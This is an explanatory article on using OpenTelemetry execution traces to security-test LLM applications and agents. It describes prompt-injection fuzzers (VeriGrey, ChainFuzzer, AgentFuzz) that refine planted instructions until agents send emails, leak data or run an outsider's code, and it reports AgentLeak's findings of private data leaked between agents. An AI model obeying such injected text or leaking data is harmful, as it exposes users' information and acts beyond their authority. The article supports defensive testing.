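# Execution traces as evidence in security assessments of AI applications

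## What a trace of an AI application is and what an outside tester sees

An execution trace is a record of the steps a program takes to handle one request. Engineers have long used traces to find the slow or broken part of a system spread over many machines. Applications built on large language models can also produce traces, which a security tester can use to see which documents the application fetched, what text it passed to the model, and what it did in other systems before it replied. A trace contains only what the developers wrote their software to record, which can differ from what happened.

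### Language-model applications, agents and tools

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. A language-model application is the ordinary software around the model. It receives a user's question, assembles the prompt, sends it to the model and uses the output. The user normally sees only the question and the reply.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a store of documents and copies the best-matching passages, called chunks, into the prompt so that the model can answer from them. In a tool call, the model writes a request to run a function, such as one that sends an email, and supplies the arguments, in this case a recipient and a text. The application's own code then runs the function.

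An agent is an application in which the model chooses the steps. The model picks an action, the application carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt, and the loop repeats. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype at the carmaker BMW that uses RAG to look up vehicle manuals and calls tools that read and change customer records.

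Tools often run on servers that belong to someone else, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common message format for reaching them. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. An MCP tool call is a short message. The sample published with the release candidate of the current version contains the method (tools/call), the tool (search) and one argument (the query "otters") (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version became final in July 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main libraries. It removed sessions, so each message is now self-contained. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, can return an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument on later calls.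 This helps anyone reading a trace, because information that used to be in connection metadata now appears among the tool's arguments.

A model reads its whole prompt as text: the developer's instructions, the user's question, the chunks and the results of earlier tool calls. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions where the model will read them, so that the model follows them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists malicious web pages, poisoned responses from outside services and compromised documents among the ways an attacker can do this without direct access to the system.

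### Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary distinguishes tests by how much the tester knows about a system's internals. *Black box testing* assumes no such knowledge, grey-box testing (listed under *focused testing*) assumes "some knowledge", and *White Box Testing* assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge".

Endpoint testing is black-box testing because the tester sends inputs to the address where the application accepts requests and judges only the responses. A tester who also reads the traces is doing grey-box testing. They see which steps ran and, if the settings allow it, the text passed between steps, but not necessarily the source code or the model's internals. Usage varies, though. Kohl and colleagues call their trace-based tests "structural", which NIST gives as another name for white-box testing.

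Kohl and colleagues want testing both from the outside and of the internals, for a reason taken from older literature on software. Tests from the outside could in principle find every bug, but only given unlimited time. Tests of the internals are finite, but they cannot reveal that a feature is missing. In security work the missing feature may be a permission check. A check that nobody wrote leaves no entry in a trace, so the tester has to know that it should be there.

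### How tracing works

Most agent frameworks that offer traces build on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains shared formats and libraries for tracing. When a request arrives, the tracing library gives it a trace identifier. Each step opens a span when it begins and closes it when it ends. The span stores a name, its start and end times, its own identifier, the trace identifier and the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. The first span, called the root, has no parent.

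OpenTelemetry's *Traces* shows this with a toy program that has three spans, all with the same trace identifier. The root span is "hello". The other two, "hello-greetings" and "hello-salutations", are siblings because both have the identifier of "hello" in their parent field. A display tool can draw the tree from these identifiers alone by collecting every span with the same trace identifier and placing each one under its parent.

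Most of the evidence is in the attributes, the named values that developers attach to a span. A value can be text, a number, true or false, or a list of these. For a span that adds an item to a shopping cart, OpenTelemetry suggests recording the user's ID, the item's ID and the cart's ID.

A span also has a status. The default value, "Unset", means that the step finished without an error. An application can email a confidential document to a stranger without an error, so a tester who searches only for failed spans will miss the leak. A tester can also miss work that the application queues for later, because that work may get its own trace, connected to the first only by an optional link.

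When one service calls another, the trace has to cross the gap between them. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes the handover. Service A puts its trace identifier and the identifier of its current span into the request. Service B reads them, opens a new span with the same trace identifier and sets A's span as the parent. On the web the two values travel in a request header named traceparent, whose format the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised. An example from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) looks like this:

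```text
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two characters give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace identifier, and the next 16 identify the calling span. The last two hold flags. The standard defines only one flag, which means that the caller may have recorded its own part of the trace. The receiving service can take this as a recommendation and decide what to record. Nothing in the header proves who wrote it, and OpenTelemetry advises services to be cautious with headers from outside because an attacker can forge them.

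MCP carries the same values inside the message, in a field named _meta. An accepted proposal from Model Context Protocol fixes the key names, because a library that used different names would break the trace. If every party follows the convention, one trace can run from the user's application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, part of the documentation for MCP's Ruby library, says that the library will pass the keys through unchanged but that the developer must connect them to a tracing system.

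OpenTelemetry has drafted conventions for spans that describe an AI application's agent runs, retrievals, model calls and tool calls. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* still lists them as "Development". Kohl and colleagues record one trace per turn, meaning one user input and one response, and add a conversation identifier that groups the turns. A long conversation can produce dozens of traces. A tester looking for prompt injection may need all the traces from a conversation, since the attacker's text can enter in one turn and take effect in a later one.

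### The sales assistant

A sales employee asks the company's assistant what discount the company agreed with a customer. The assistant replies "12%". The trace of this exchange has four spans. Sales staff are allowed to open the documents that chunks d1, d2 and d3 come from, but only the legal department is allowed to open the document that d4 comes from.

| Span | Parent | What the span holds |
|---|---|---|
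| 1. Agent | None (root) | The employee's question and the final answer, "12%" |
| 2. Retrieval | Span 1 | The search query and the four chunks it returned: d1, d2, d3 and d4 |
| 3. Model call | Span 1 | A prompt with the question and the text of all four chunks; a response with the answer and a request to call send_email |
| 4. Tool call (send_email) | Span 1 | The arguments: a recipient outside the company, a subject line and a body that states the discount; the tool's result, "sent" |

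The trace contains this much detail only because the developers switched on content capture, the setting that stores prompts, responses and tool arguments. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says tracing libraries should omit this content by default because it is bulky and often sensitive. With the default setting, the tester would still see that a retrieval, a model call and a send_email call took place, and when, but not the prompt or the email's recipient and body.

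Span 4's parent link to the agent span shows that the email step ran during this request, but not that the model generated a call for it. To check that, the tester compares the tool call identifier in the model's response with the one on the tool span.

An endpoint tester has the question and "12%". The table sets out what each view supports.

| What the tester wants to know | From the endpoint | From the trace |
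|---|---|---|
| Is the discount right? | Yes or no, once the tester has checked the contract | The same, and which chunks state a discount |
| Which chunks did the search return? | No conclusion | d1, d2, d3 and d4 |
| Did the text of d4 reach the model? | No conclusion | Yes, the recorded prompt contains it |
| Did the answer depend on d4? | No conclusion | Still open: the model had d4 but may have answered from another chunk |
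| Did the application do anything besides answer? | No conclusion | It called send_email with the recorded arguments |
| Why did the model ask for the email? | No conclusion | The prompt narrows down the candidates without proving which text was the cause |
| Did the email arrive? | No conclusion | Still open: the tool reported success, and delivery happens elsewhere |

An endpoint tester would probably pass this answer because it is short and correct, and nothing in it looks confidential. The tester could keep asking questions in the hope that the assistant quotes d4, which would expose the problem, but even a hundred harmless replies would not rule it out. The trace of a single run is enough to establish that d4 was in the prompt.

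However, the trace alone does not establish that the assistant broke a rule, so the tester has to supply the rule. The company may want its assistant to confirm discounts to customers by email, in which case span 4 is intended behaviour. Similarly, a retrieval span may not record who is allowed to open a document, so the tester may have to look up the permissions for d4 in the document system.

Kohl and colleagues rely on the same contrast in ordinary quality testing. In one of their tests, a driver gives the BMW assistant a new phone number. The test ignores the wording of the reply and checks the trace for a call to the tool that updates customer records, with the new number among its arguments. If the assistant confirmed the change without making that call, it would fail the test. The test also works in other languages if the driver's message is translated, with no other changes. The evidence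 for the method's benefits is qualitative and comes from the developers' own experience. Kohl and colleagues say that a large quantitative study is still missing.

*AgentLeak* measures the gap for one kind of failure, leaks of private data. El Yagoubi and colleagues gave multi-agent systems tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, along with private data, only part of which each task needed. They then searched the final outputs, the messages between agents and the shared memory for data the task did not need. In one workflow they had audited earlier, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that exposed no unneeded data, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

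Across 4,979 runs, 27.2% leaked in the final output and 68.9% leaked in at least one of the three places. In 2,076 runs, the leak was internal and the final output was clean. These were 41.7% of all runs and about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere, although the paper's abstract gives 41.7% as the share of violations. Judged by final outputs alone, the multi-agent systems looked safer than single agents, which leaked in 43.2% of cases.

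These figures use a strict definition of a leak, which includes unneeded data passed between two agents of the same system even if no outsider ever reads it. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones, so the rates may not carry over. But with any model, a tester who reads only final outputs cannot see the messages between agents.

### Where the record and the events part

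Spans come from instrumentation, the code that opens a span, fills in its attributes and closes it. Libraries supply some of this code, and developers write the rest. Applications often run tools from their own code, which automatic instrumentation may not cover, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument those calls themselves. If the sales assistant's developers had not done this for send_email, the trace would have three spans and look complete. The model's response would still contain the request to send an email, but the tester could not tell whether the application had acted on it.

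A recorded span can contain a wrong value. According to OpenTelemetry, the attribute that names a model's provider is based on the instrumentation's "best knowledge" and "may differ from the actual model provider". Many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models, so a library that infers the provider from the format may record the wrong name.

Sampling creates further gaps. Recording every request under heavy load takes a lot of resources, so operators often record only some of them. W3C warns that if each component samples independently, all traces will contain fragmented data.

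Where the recording code sits matters just as much. If it runs straight after the search, span 2 lists four chunks. The application might then drop d4 because the employee works in sales, and build the prompt without it. A tester who had only the retrieval span would report a leak that never occurred. The prompt recorded in span 3 would correct the mistake, provided the instrumentation captured it exactly as the application sent it. The tool span carries the same risk. If the application replaces the recipient's address after the instrumentation has stored the arguments, the trace shows an outsider as the recipient of an email that went to a colleague.

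## Which trace fields matter for security

A trace store can hold dozens of attributes for every span, and most of them describe speed or cost. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI (the GenAI conventions) give each attribute a fixed name, usually beginning with gen_ai, so one search can work on applications by different developers. They also give each attribute a requirement level, and the attributes a security tester needs most, such as the prompt and the tool arguments, have the weakest level.

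### Requirement levels

Each attribute has one of four requirement levels. Instrumentation must record a *required* attribute on every span of the relevant kind. It must record a *conditionally required* attribute whenever a stated condition holds, such as the operation ending in an error. It should record a *recommended* attribute by default if the value is easy to get, and an *opt-in* attribute only if someone has switched it on.

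Nobody enforces these levels, and a trace store will usually accept a span that lacks a required attribute. Coverage also takes work. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), instrumenting each new framework "takes substantial engineering time", and developers then have to maintain the code as the framework changes. The post mentions Weaver, a tool that checks recorded data against the conventions. A tester can ask the developers to run it before the test to learn which required fields are missing.

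### The security questions that each field answers

The attribute gen_ai.operation.name identifies the kind of step. Its most useful values for a tester are chat (a model call), retrieval (a search), invoke_agent (a run of an agent) and execute_tool (a tool the application ran). The table gives the levels for these spans as OpenTelemetry published them before moving the conventions in June 2026. The last two rows cover MCP messages.

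| Field | Span | Requirement level | Security question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | All four | Required | What kind of step ran? |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | chat, invoke_agent | Conditionally required | Which other traces belong to this conversation? |
| gen_ai.agent.id, gen_ai.agent.name, gen_ai.agent.version | invoke_agent | Conditionally required | Which agent acted, and which build of it? |
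| gen_ai.data_source.id | retrieval, invoke_agent | Conditionally required | Which document store did the application search? |
| gen_ai.retrieval.query.text | retrieval | Opt-in | What did the application search for? |
| gen_ai.retrieval.documents | retrieval | Opt-in | Which documents came back? |
| gen_ai.response.model, server.address | chat | Recommended | Which model answered, and where did the prompt go? |
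| gen_ai.system_instructions | chat | Opt-in | What rules did the developer give the model? |
| gen_ai.input.messages | chat | Opt-in | What text reached the model? |
| gen_ai.output.messages | chat | Opt-in | What did the model reply, and which tool calls did it request? |
| gen_ai.tool.definitions | chat | Opt-in | Which tools could the model have called? |
| gen_ai.tool.name | execute_tool | Recommended | Which tool ran? |
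| gen_ai.tool.call.id | execute_tool | Recommended | Which request by the model does this run belong to? |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | execute_tool | Opt-in | What did the application tell the tool to do? |
| gen_ai.tool.call.result | execute_tool | Opt-in | What did the tool return? |
| mcp.method.name | MCP | Required | What did the client ask the MCP server for? |
| mcp.protocol.version, mcp.session.id | MCP | Recommended | Which version of MCP was in use, and which session, if any? |

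By default, a retrieval span records the operation and usually the document store, but not the query or the results. In the sales assistant's trace, span 2 would therefore not include d4, the legal department's chunk.

When developers switch on the document list, OpenTelemetry asks for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each entry. The identifier is more useful to a tester, who can use it to look up who may open the document. The score measures only how well the entry matched the query. OpenTelemetry warns that the query text may be sensitive but gives no such warning about the document list, so a tester whose client refuses to release prompts can reasonably ask for the identifiers alone. Recording them may need a separate setting, because OpenTelemetry's advice on content capture covers only instructions, inputs and outputs.

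A search for retrieval spans may miss some retrievals, because an agent can also search by calling a tool, and that step may appear as an execute_tool span. The gen_ai.tool.type attribute helps identify these spans, since its value "datastore" marks a tool that queries external data.

The system instructions field holds only instructions that the application sends separately from the chat history. Instructions that the developer puts in the history belong in gen_ai.input.messages, so the model may have had instructions even if the system instructions field is empty.

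The input messages are the best place to look for injected text. The instrumentation must list them in the order the application sent them, and each has a role, such as "user" or "tool". A "tool" message contains what a tool returned, which an outsider may have written. Document chunks that the application pasted into the user's message have no such label, so the tester has to recognise them by comparing them with the stored documents. The recorded text may be incomplete, because OpenTelemetry lets instrumentation offer settings that filter or shorten messages.

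For agent runs, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also uses the span kind, a standard property of every span, to distinguish agents in the application's own process (INTERNAL) from remote agent services (normally CLIENT). A CLIENT span means the request probably left the application for another service, where someone else may control the logs and permissions.

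### One span with content capture off and on

Span 4 of the sales assistant's trace, the email, might look like this with content capture off:

```text
name                      execute_tool send_email
gen_ai.operation.name     execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name          send_email
gen_ai.tool.type          function
gen_ai.tool.description   Send an email from the user's account
gen_ai.tool.call.id       call_7Qd2
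```

With content capture on, the same span has two more attributes:

```text
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"to": "buyer@customer.example",
                              "subject": "Your discount",
                              "body": "We confirm a discount of 12%."}
gen_ai.tool.call.result      {"status": "sent"}
```

Without the arguments, the tester cannot tell whether the email went to a colleague or a customer. The call identifier is also of little use by itself, because the matching identifier is in the model's output messages, which are opt-in too.

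Traces can still contain some weaker clues when content capture is off. The tool's description is a recommended attribute, so a tester may be able to check a description supplied by an outside MCP server for planted instructions. The reason the model stopped generating is also recommended. OpenAI's chat interface, for example, gives this reason as "tool_calls" when the model generates a tool call.

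The number of input tokens (word fragments) gives a rough idea of how much text reached the model. A tester could ask the same question from two accounts with different permissions and compare the counts. Equal counts would suggest, without proving, that both prompts contained the same chunks. Holloran (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that Anthropic's input count excludes text read from or written to the provider's cache, whereas OpenAI's count and the OpenTelemetry convention include it. If the instrumentation copies Anthropic's count without adding the cached tokens, a long prompt can look short.

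Developers can also store the content elsewhere and put only a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large or sensitive data, and suggests recording content directly on spans in settings such as pre-production. A tester of a production system may therefore need access to a second store. There is no common way yet to record the reference, so the tester has to ask the developers which attribute holds it.

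The second store may contain more than the traces do, because the code that uploads the content should run even for requests that sampling leaves out. That code may also change the messages before uploading them, and any copy on the span should then contain the changed version. A prompt in the trace can therefore differ from the one the model received, even when every component follows the conventions.

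### MCP spans

MCP has its own attributes, which begin with mcp. *Mcp*, a reference page for the Koog agent framework, lists only one of them, the method name, as required for all MCP operations. The method name distinguishes a tool call from other requests, such as reading a file. The page lists the session identifier as recommended when the request is part of a session. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so a missing identifier is normal on newer servers. A tester should check the protocol version before treating it as a gap.

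The attribute mcp.resource.uri holds the address of a resource the client requested. OpenTelemetry's example addresses point to a PDF in a user's documents folder and the schema of a customer database. The address can identify a document even if the developers did not enable the document list for retrieval spans.

One tool call can produce an execute_tool span from the agent framework, an MCP span from the client and another from the server. A tester who counts spans could therefore report three emails when the assistant sent one. The tester may not be able to get the server's span if another company runs the server and keeps its own traces.

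### Status and versions

OpenTelemetry has not finished the conventions. It formed a working group for them in April 2024, at first to cover model calls, according to Greptime (2026), and the scope later grew to include agents and MCP. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions. The new repository marked them as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in the repository was still marked "Development" and warned that attribute names could change.

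Business Tech Navigator reports that the working group "has released the stable specification" in the new repository, which contradicts both Wang and Holloran. Readers can check the current status in the repository's list of releases and in the status line at the top of each document.

The old documentation can mislead in the opposite direction, by making current names look retired. Wang explains that the old definitions count as deprecated only because they moved. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the former list of attributes, marks the current names as "Moved" and lists retired names in a separate table. One of these is gen_ai.system, now gen_ai.provider.name. Two others, gen_ai.prompt and gen_ai.completion, held the text of prompts and responses.

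Retired field names remain common. OpenTelemetry told the maintainers of existing instrumentation built on version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep the old names by default. Developers get the newer names only if they set the variable OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN to gen_ai_latest_experimental and the library supports it. Two applications in the same company can therefore use different names for the same field, even if both teams followed the instructions.

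### OpenInference and the trace stores

Arize AI, the company behind the open-source trace store Phoenix, maintains a separate set of names called OpenInference. OpenInference attributes are attached to ordinary OpenTelemetry spans, so both sets of names can appear in one trace store. Langfuse and LangSmith, two other widely used trace stores, use their own labels for step types. The table lists the three products' labels as of 2025.

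| Step | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference (Phoenix) | Langfuse | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | chat | LLM | generation | llm |
| Search | retrieval | RETRIEVER | retriever | retriever |
| Agent run | invoke_agent | AGENT | agent | chain |
| Tool run | execute_tool | TOOL | tool | tool |
| Guardrail check | No value | GUARDRAIL | guardrail | No type of its own |

OpenInference has fields for a retrieved document's text and metadata as well as its identifier and score. Its libraries also record inputs and outputs unless the developer hides them, so a tester will often find prompts in a Phoenix trace that an OpenTelemetry library would have left out. Its guardrail type lets a tester list every recorded guardrail check with one search. Agent runs are harder to pick out in LangSmith, because its "chain" label also covers many ordinary steps.

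Some trace stores translate field names from one vocabulary to another. Vitale (2026), in *Spring AI Observability with Langfuse, OpenTelemetry, and Arconia*, sends OpenTelemetry traces from a Java application to Langfuse, which displays the prompt, response and tool calls. TruLens, by contrast, does not reinterpret arbitrary OpenTelemetry spans and keeps exactly the fields the application supplied, according to its *Semantic Conventions*.

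A collector, a program that receives traces and forwards them to the store, can also translate traces before they are stored. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) covers converting different GenAI formats into one and removing sensitive content in the collector. Field names in the store may therefore differ from those in the application's source code, so a tester should use the names in the store.

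### Searches that silently return nothing

Suppose the tester wants every email that the sales assistant sent outside the company. In a generic query language, the search might be:

```text
gen_ai.operation.name = "execute_tool"
AND gen_ai.tool.name = "send_email"
AND gen_ai.tool.call.arguments.to NOT LIKE "%@company.example"
```

The search returns no rows. This could mean that the assistant never emailed an outsider, but the same empty result has several other possible causes:

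- Content capture is off. The arguments do not exist, and in most query languages a comparison with a missing value does not count as a match.
- The arguments are there as one long string. OpenTelemetry allows this where a span cannot hold structured values, and the query then finds no separate field called "to".
- The application uses OpenInference. The span has the type TOOL and the attribute tool.name, and nothing on it begins with gen_ai.
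- The developers guessed a name. OpenObserve, which makes a trace store, warns against mcp.tool.name, which looks right but which the conventions do not define. MCP spans use gen_ai.tool.name.
- The software has names of its own. Drupal's *[Layer 2] Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions (gen_ai.*)* describes a module for the website software Drupal that recorded "provider" and "model" under those bare names. The proposed fix records both sets of names for a while, so that existing searches keep working.

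None of these produces an error message. Searches for prompts can also fail because developers can send captured content to events, which are separate records that a search of spans may not cover. Holloran lists four settings for content capture: none, spans only, events only, or both. With "events only", capture is on but the spans contain no prompts.

Guides disagree about the name of the setting that turns on content capture. Holloran calls it OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT, while TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, gives a name ending in CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT. A developer who uses the wrong name for a given library will leave capture off without any warning, because programs ignore settings they don't read.

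A tester should test the search before relying on it. They make the assistant send an email to an outside address they control, then check that the search finds it. If it doesn't, they can open that trace by hand, see which names and formats it uses, and rewrite the query. An empty result is worth reporting only after the search has found a known case. The tester should repeat the check for each application and after each library upgrade.

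### What the standard fields leave out

Even with every opt-in field switched on, the trace would not show the tester the permissions. The document list has no standard field for who may open a document, and the GenAI attributes include none for the user's identity or rights. The agent's identifier and version show which software ran but, as TinyFish points out, not who authorised it to act.

TinyFish also found no attribute in the conventions for whether a policy permitted a tool call, whether a person approved it, or whether it stayed within a stated scope. The conventions do have fields for evaluation results, with labels such as "pass", but these record scores for qualities such as relevance, so "pass" does not mean that a call was permitted.

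Developers can record the missing facts as custom attributes. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability* proposes names for some of these, including one for whether a policy check allowed or denied an action. Without these attributes, the tester has to look up the employee's rights in the company's directory, the permissions on d4, and any approval of the email wherever the company records approvals. Rights and permissions may have changed since the request, so the tester needs the trace to record the ones that applied at the time.

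## Whether reading traces finds more vulnerabilities

Traces help a tester notice failures when the reply looks harmless, as the AgentLeak audit found for private data. Experiments suggest that traces also help the tester choose what to try next, mainly for attacks that take several steps, but that they account for less of the improvement than the headline figures imply.

### Tool calls in place of code coverage

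Most of these experiments adapt fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many automatically altered inputs. A grey-box fuzzer records which branches of the code each input runs, known as coverage. When an altered input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Fuzzing has a strong record on ordinary software. OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing service, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects.

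Code coverage is a poor guide to what an agent does. An agent may run the same surrounding code whether it reads a file or overwrites it, because the model makes that choice. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, therefore use the sequence of tool calls as the coverage measure. Their fuzzer, also called VeriGrey, looks for prompt injection through content that the agent reads while it works. It runs in a loop:

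1. A small wrapper around each tool logs the tool's name and arguments whenever the agent calls it.
2. The fuzzer starts with one planted text for each attack goal. It runs the agent on a normal user task, lets it encounter the text, and stores the resulting sequence of calls.
3. The fuzzer picks a stored text and decides how many new versions to make. The text earns one version for a tool that no earlier run had used, one for a new transition from one tool to the next, and one for a new sequence as a whole.
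4. A language model writes the new versions. Its prompt includes the old text and the tool calls that followed from it.
5. The fuzzer runs the agent on each version. If the agent achieves the attack goal, the fuzzer records a vulnerability. If the attack fails but the sequence is new, the fuzzer keeps the version for another round.

Suppose the goal is to make the sales assistant email a contract to an outside address, and the tester has planted text in a document that the assistant retrieves. The fuzzer might record these runs:

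| Run | Tool calls | What is new | What the fuzzer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_documents | First run | Stores the text as a starting point |
| 2 | search_documents, search_documents | Transition and sequence | Keeps the text, makes two versions |
| 3 | search_documents, find_contact | Tool, transition and sequence | Keeps the text, makes three versions |
| 4 | search_documents, find_contact | Nothing | Discards the text |
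| 5 | search_documents, find_contact, send_email | Attack goal achieved | Records a vulnerability |

The employee could receive the same correct answer in all five runs. A fuzzer that used only the replies would have no basis for ranking the text from run 3 above the others, although that text brought the assistant a step closer to sending the email.

The rule rewards new behaviour, whether or not it is dangerous. A text that makes the assistant open a harmless calendar tool for the first time gets as many new versions as the text in run 3. The method also works best with content capture on, because without the tool arguments the fuzzer cannot detect when the assistant calls a previously used tool on a new target.

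### The comparison with black-box fuzzing

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email and calendars, team messages, travel bookings or bank payments. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks. Each workplace also has a list of attack goals, each with a hand-written check for whether the agent achieved it.

Each user task was a separate campaign, in which a fuzzer could run the agent up to 100 times and tried to achieve every attack goal at least once. Campaigns had 8.7 goals on average. There were 582 campaigns across two methods and three models. The table shows the average share of goals achieved.

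| Model behind the agent | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

The paper's abstract describes the GPT-4.1 result as "33% additional efficacy", but VeriGrey's success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the baseline's, or almost double it.

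The choice of baseline may have widened the gap. *AGENTVIGIL*, by Wang, Siu and colleagues, describes a black-box method that uses a tree search to decide which inputs to develop. Zhang and colleagues could not find public code for it, so they wrote their own black-box fuzzer inspired by it. Their fuzzer keeps every new version of an input and alters each one once, without ranking them, so the original method might have scored higher.

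Both fuzzers also had AgentDojo's checks, which an endpoint tester lacks, to establish whether each attack had worked. The experiment therefore measures how well traces guide the search for attacks, but not how much they help testers recognise a successful one, so the full advantage of traces over endpoint testing could be larger than these figures.

### How much of the gain comes from traces

VeriGrey differs from the baseline both in its use of traces and in how it writes its inputs. It fits the planted text to the user's task so that the attack looks like part of the work. Zhang and colleagues switched off each of these features in turn and repeated the 97 campaigns on GPT-4.1. AgentDojo grades its attack goals by how many steps they take and how sensitive the action is.

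| Version of the fuzzer | Easy goals | Medium goals | Hard goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |
| Trace feedback without the new inputs | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| New inputs without trace feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| Both (VeriGrey) | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |

Removing trace feedback lowered the fuzzer's overall result by 11.1 points. Removing the new inputs lowered it by 25.8 points according to the paper, although the two rates it reports differ by 26.7 points. Most of the 33-point gain over the baseline therefore comes from better-written inputs. With those inputs and no traces, the fuzzer still beat the baseline by 21.9 points.

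Traces matter most for hard goals, where removing the feedback lowers the success rate by 21.7 points, cutting it in half. Yet the version with feedback and ordinary inputs did only 2.1 points better than the baseline on the same goals. A likely reason is that an agent that ignores the planted text does its normal work, so its traces contain nothing the fuzzer can use. Once the agent starts to comply, the trace shows how far it got. Zhang and colleagues add that the feedback favours inputs that lead to long sequences of calls, which hard goals usually require.

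This kind of progress occurred in a trial on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. For one goal, the agent tried to follow the planted instructions and failed twice, using a different shell command each time, before an attempt eventually succeeded. In this trial, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals and the black-box fuzzer achieved six.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the ablation covers only GPT-4.1, with one campaign per task for each version, which is too few to show how much the results would vary by chance. On the other two models, traces and new inputs together added only 10.6 and 14.1 points, and traces may account for just a few of those.

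The benefit probably also depends on how many tools the agent has. In a smaller test on 31 user tasks, Zhang and colleagues added a filter that allowed only the tools needed for the user's task. VeriGrey's success rate fell from 69.7% to 17.4% and the baseline's from 41.2% to 12.8%, narrowing the gap to under five points. An agent with few tools can produce few distinct tool sequences, so tool coverage barely distinguishes one run from another. For an assistant that can only search documents, a tester would learn more from which documents it retrieves.

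### Steering an agent along a suspected path

Searching for new sequences suits a tester who does not know where the weakness lies. If the tester already suspects a particular chain of tools, they can compare each trace with that chain. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison to find vulnerabilities that arise when one tool's output becomes another tool's input. In its example, an agent searches the web for a software patch, then downloads, saves and runs a file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's machine.

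ChainFuzzer first examined the source code of 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools and identified 199 tools that could pass their input to a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It then worked backwards to find other tools that could supply that input, which gave 2,388 candidate chains.

In the next stage, a language model writes a request meant to lead the agent through the chain. ChainFuzzer runs the request and compares the trace with the intended sequence. The trace might show, for example, that the agent skipped a step or that a later tool needed a file no earlier tool had created. The model then rewrites the part of the request that caused the problem. This repeats until the agent follows the whole chain five times in a row or the budget runs out.

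Wu and colleagues tested the repaired requests on 200 chains with ten runs each. The agent completed the full chain in 27.05% of runs with the original requests and 95.45% with the repaired ones. In the full test, ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, so a tester who examined each tool separately would have missed them.

Without the repair stage, the total fell from 365 to 96. Removing the stage takes away both the traces and the repeated rewriting, so this difference, though much larger than VeriGrey's, can't be credited to traces alone. Wu and colleagues did not test a version that rewrote each request just as often using only the agent's replies. Extra attempts alone would probably have repaired some requests.

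The stages also depend on one another. Removing the search for chains reduced the number of vulnerabilities found to 63, and removing the stage that varies the attack content reduced it to 132. The losses from removing each of the three stages add up to far more than 365, so the 269 vulnerabilities lost without the repair stage don't measure what traces contribute.

ChainFuzzer reads source code, so it is more than a grey-box method. A tester who has traces but no code could still use the repair loop, but would have to work out the chains from the tool definitions, if the traces include them. In 225 of the 365 cases, the attacker is the person typing the request. Whether those cases count as vulnerabilities depends on the deployment. Making an agent run a command matters much more on a company's server than on the user's own laptop.

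Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, offer a cleaner test of trace-guided selection. Their fuzzer, AgentFuzz, also starts from source code and looks for requests that reach a dangerous operation. Its traces are more detailed than a list of tool calls, because they record the functions and classes that ran inside the application. AgentFuzz gives each request a score and develops the one with the highest:

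```text
score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 / x − P
```

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the names in the trace match the route to the dangerous operation. The distance x is the length of the shortest path through the code from any function in the trace to that operation. P is a penalty that grows each time the fuzzer reuses the request or its route, so that the fuzzer tries others.

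AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of 20 applications. When Liu and colleagues replaced its scoring with random selection, it found 26. When they kept the distance but removed the rating, it found 27. The distance by itself therefore added only one vulnerability, and most of the benefit came from interpreting what the functions in the trace were for. AgentFuzz also uses traces to rewrite requests, and it still did so under random selection, so traces may account for more than eight of the vulnerabilities.

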